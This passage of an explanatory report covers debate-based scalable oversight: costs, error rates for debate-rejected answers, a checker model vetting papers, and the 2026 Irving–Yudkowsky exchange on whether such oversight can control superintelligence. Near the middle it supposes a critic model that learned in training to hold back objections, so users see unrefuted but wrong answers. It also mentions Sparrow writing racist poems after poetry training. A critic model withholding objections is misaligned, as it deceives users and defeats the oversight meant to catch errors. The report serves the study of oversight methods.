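The OpenAI team's target was ten minutes. A model judge costs far less than a human one. The MATH experiment cost about half a cent per debate, including training, or about $50 for 10,000 debates. Those were short debates about school mathematics between small models, so a debate over a research paper would cost much more. A company can run many debates at once, but the turns within each debate still take time.

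Buhl and colleagues reserve their most extensive check for the agent's final paper. The developer trains a separate "checker" version of the model, which debates the paper *n* times, and uses the paper only if it passes every time. But if the 20 wrong answers survived the first debate because of a weakness the judge always has, they will survive the next two as well.

An answer that loses a debate may still be right, especially if few answers were wrong to begin with. With one debate per answer, the company rejects 575 answers, but only 80 of them, or 14 percent, are wrong. If half of all answers were wrong to begin with, 94 percent of the rejected ones would be wrong. A user should therefore read the objection that decided the debate and check it directly if possible. A loss doesn't establish that the opposite answer is true. Resubmitting the same answer until it wins would also be a mistake,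 because under these assumptions a wrong answer has a 67 percent chance of winning at least one of five debates.

Treating a tie as no answer is safest. The user can then ask a narrower question, look for evidence that doesn't depend on the debaters, or decide as they would have without the AI system.

Debating every answer doesn't remove the need for good training. A critic that learned to hold back certain objections in training will probably hold them back when a user is relying on it, and the user will see an answer that looks as if the critic couldn't refute it.

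### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. They met in Berkeley at an ILIAD conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. In *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky opens with the position that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

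Yudkowsky's objection is about alignment in general, but it applies to the safety case because the case depends so much on the company. Its staff would have to keep the datacentre isolated, retrain on schedule and discard papers that fail a check, even when a competitor is moving faster. UK AISI suggests having outsiders regularly verify that the company is following the protocol.

Irving's disagreement doesn't come from confidence in existing methods. In an interview that 80,000 Hours host Reed recorded on 29 June 2026, he said the AI companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that there was no strong argument that it would. Nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system, that any of the scalable oversight methods in use will keep working. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate doesn't contradict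 this, because it covers only stable arguments.

Irving also said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. A model may be much better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence against it, so the wrong side can win by default. He added that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. We may therefore learn little from experiments with these models about how superintelligent debaters would behave.

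He is also wary of assuming that good behaviour in one kind of task will carry over to another. Around 2022, he worked on DeepMind's Sparrow, which was trained mostly to answer factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions acceptably but readily wrote racist poems. When Reed suggested that more capable models would generalise better, Irving agreed that they might but thought developers were relying on this too heavily. Similarly, a model that learned honesty by debating factual questions might not be honest on other tasks.

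Resolution plans to use theory and small experiments to find out which methods fail against a particular obstacle, and then recommend the better ones to AI companies. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thought in November that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.
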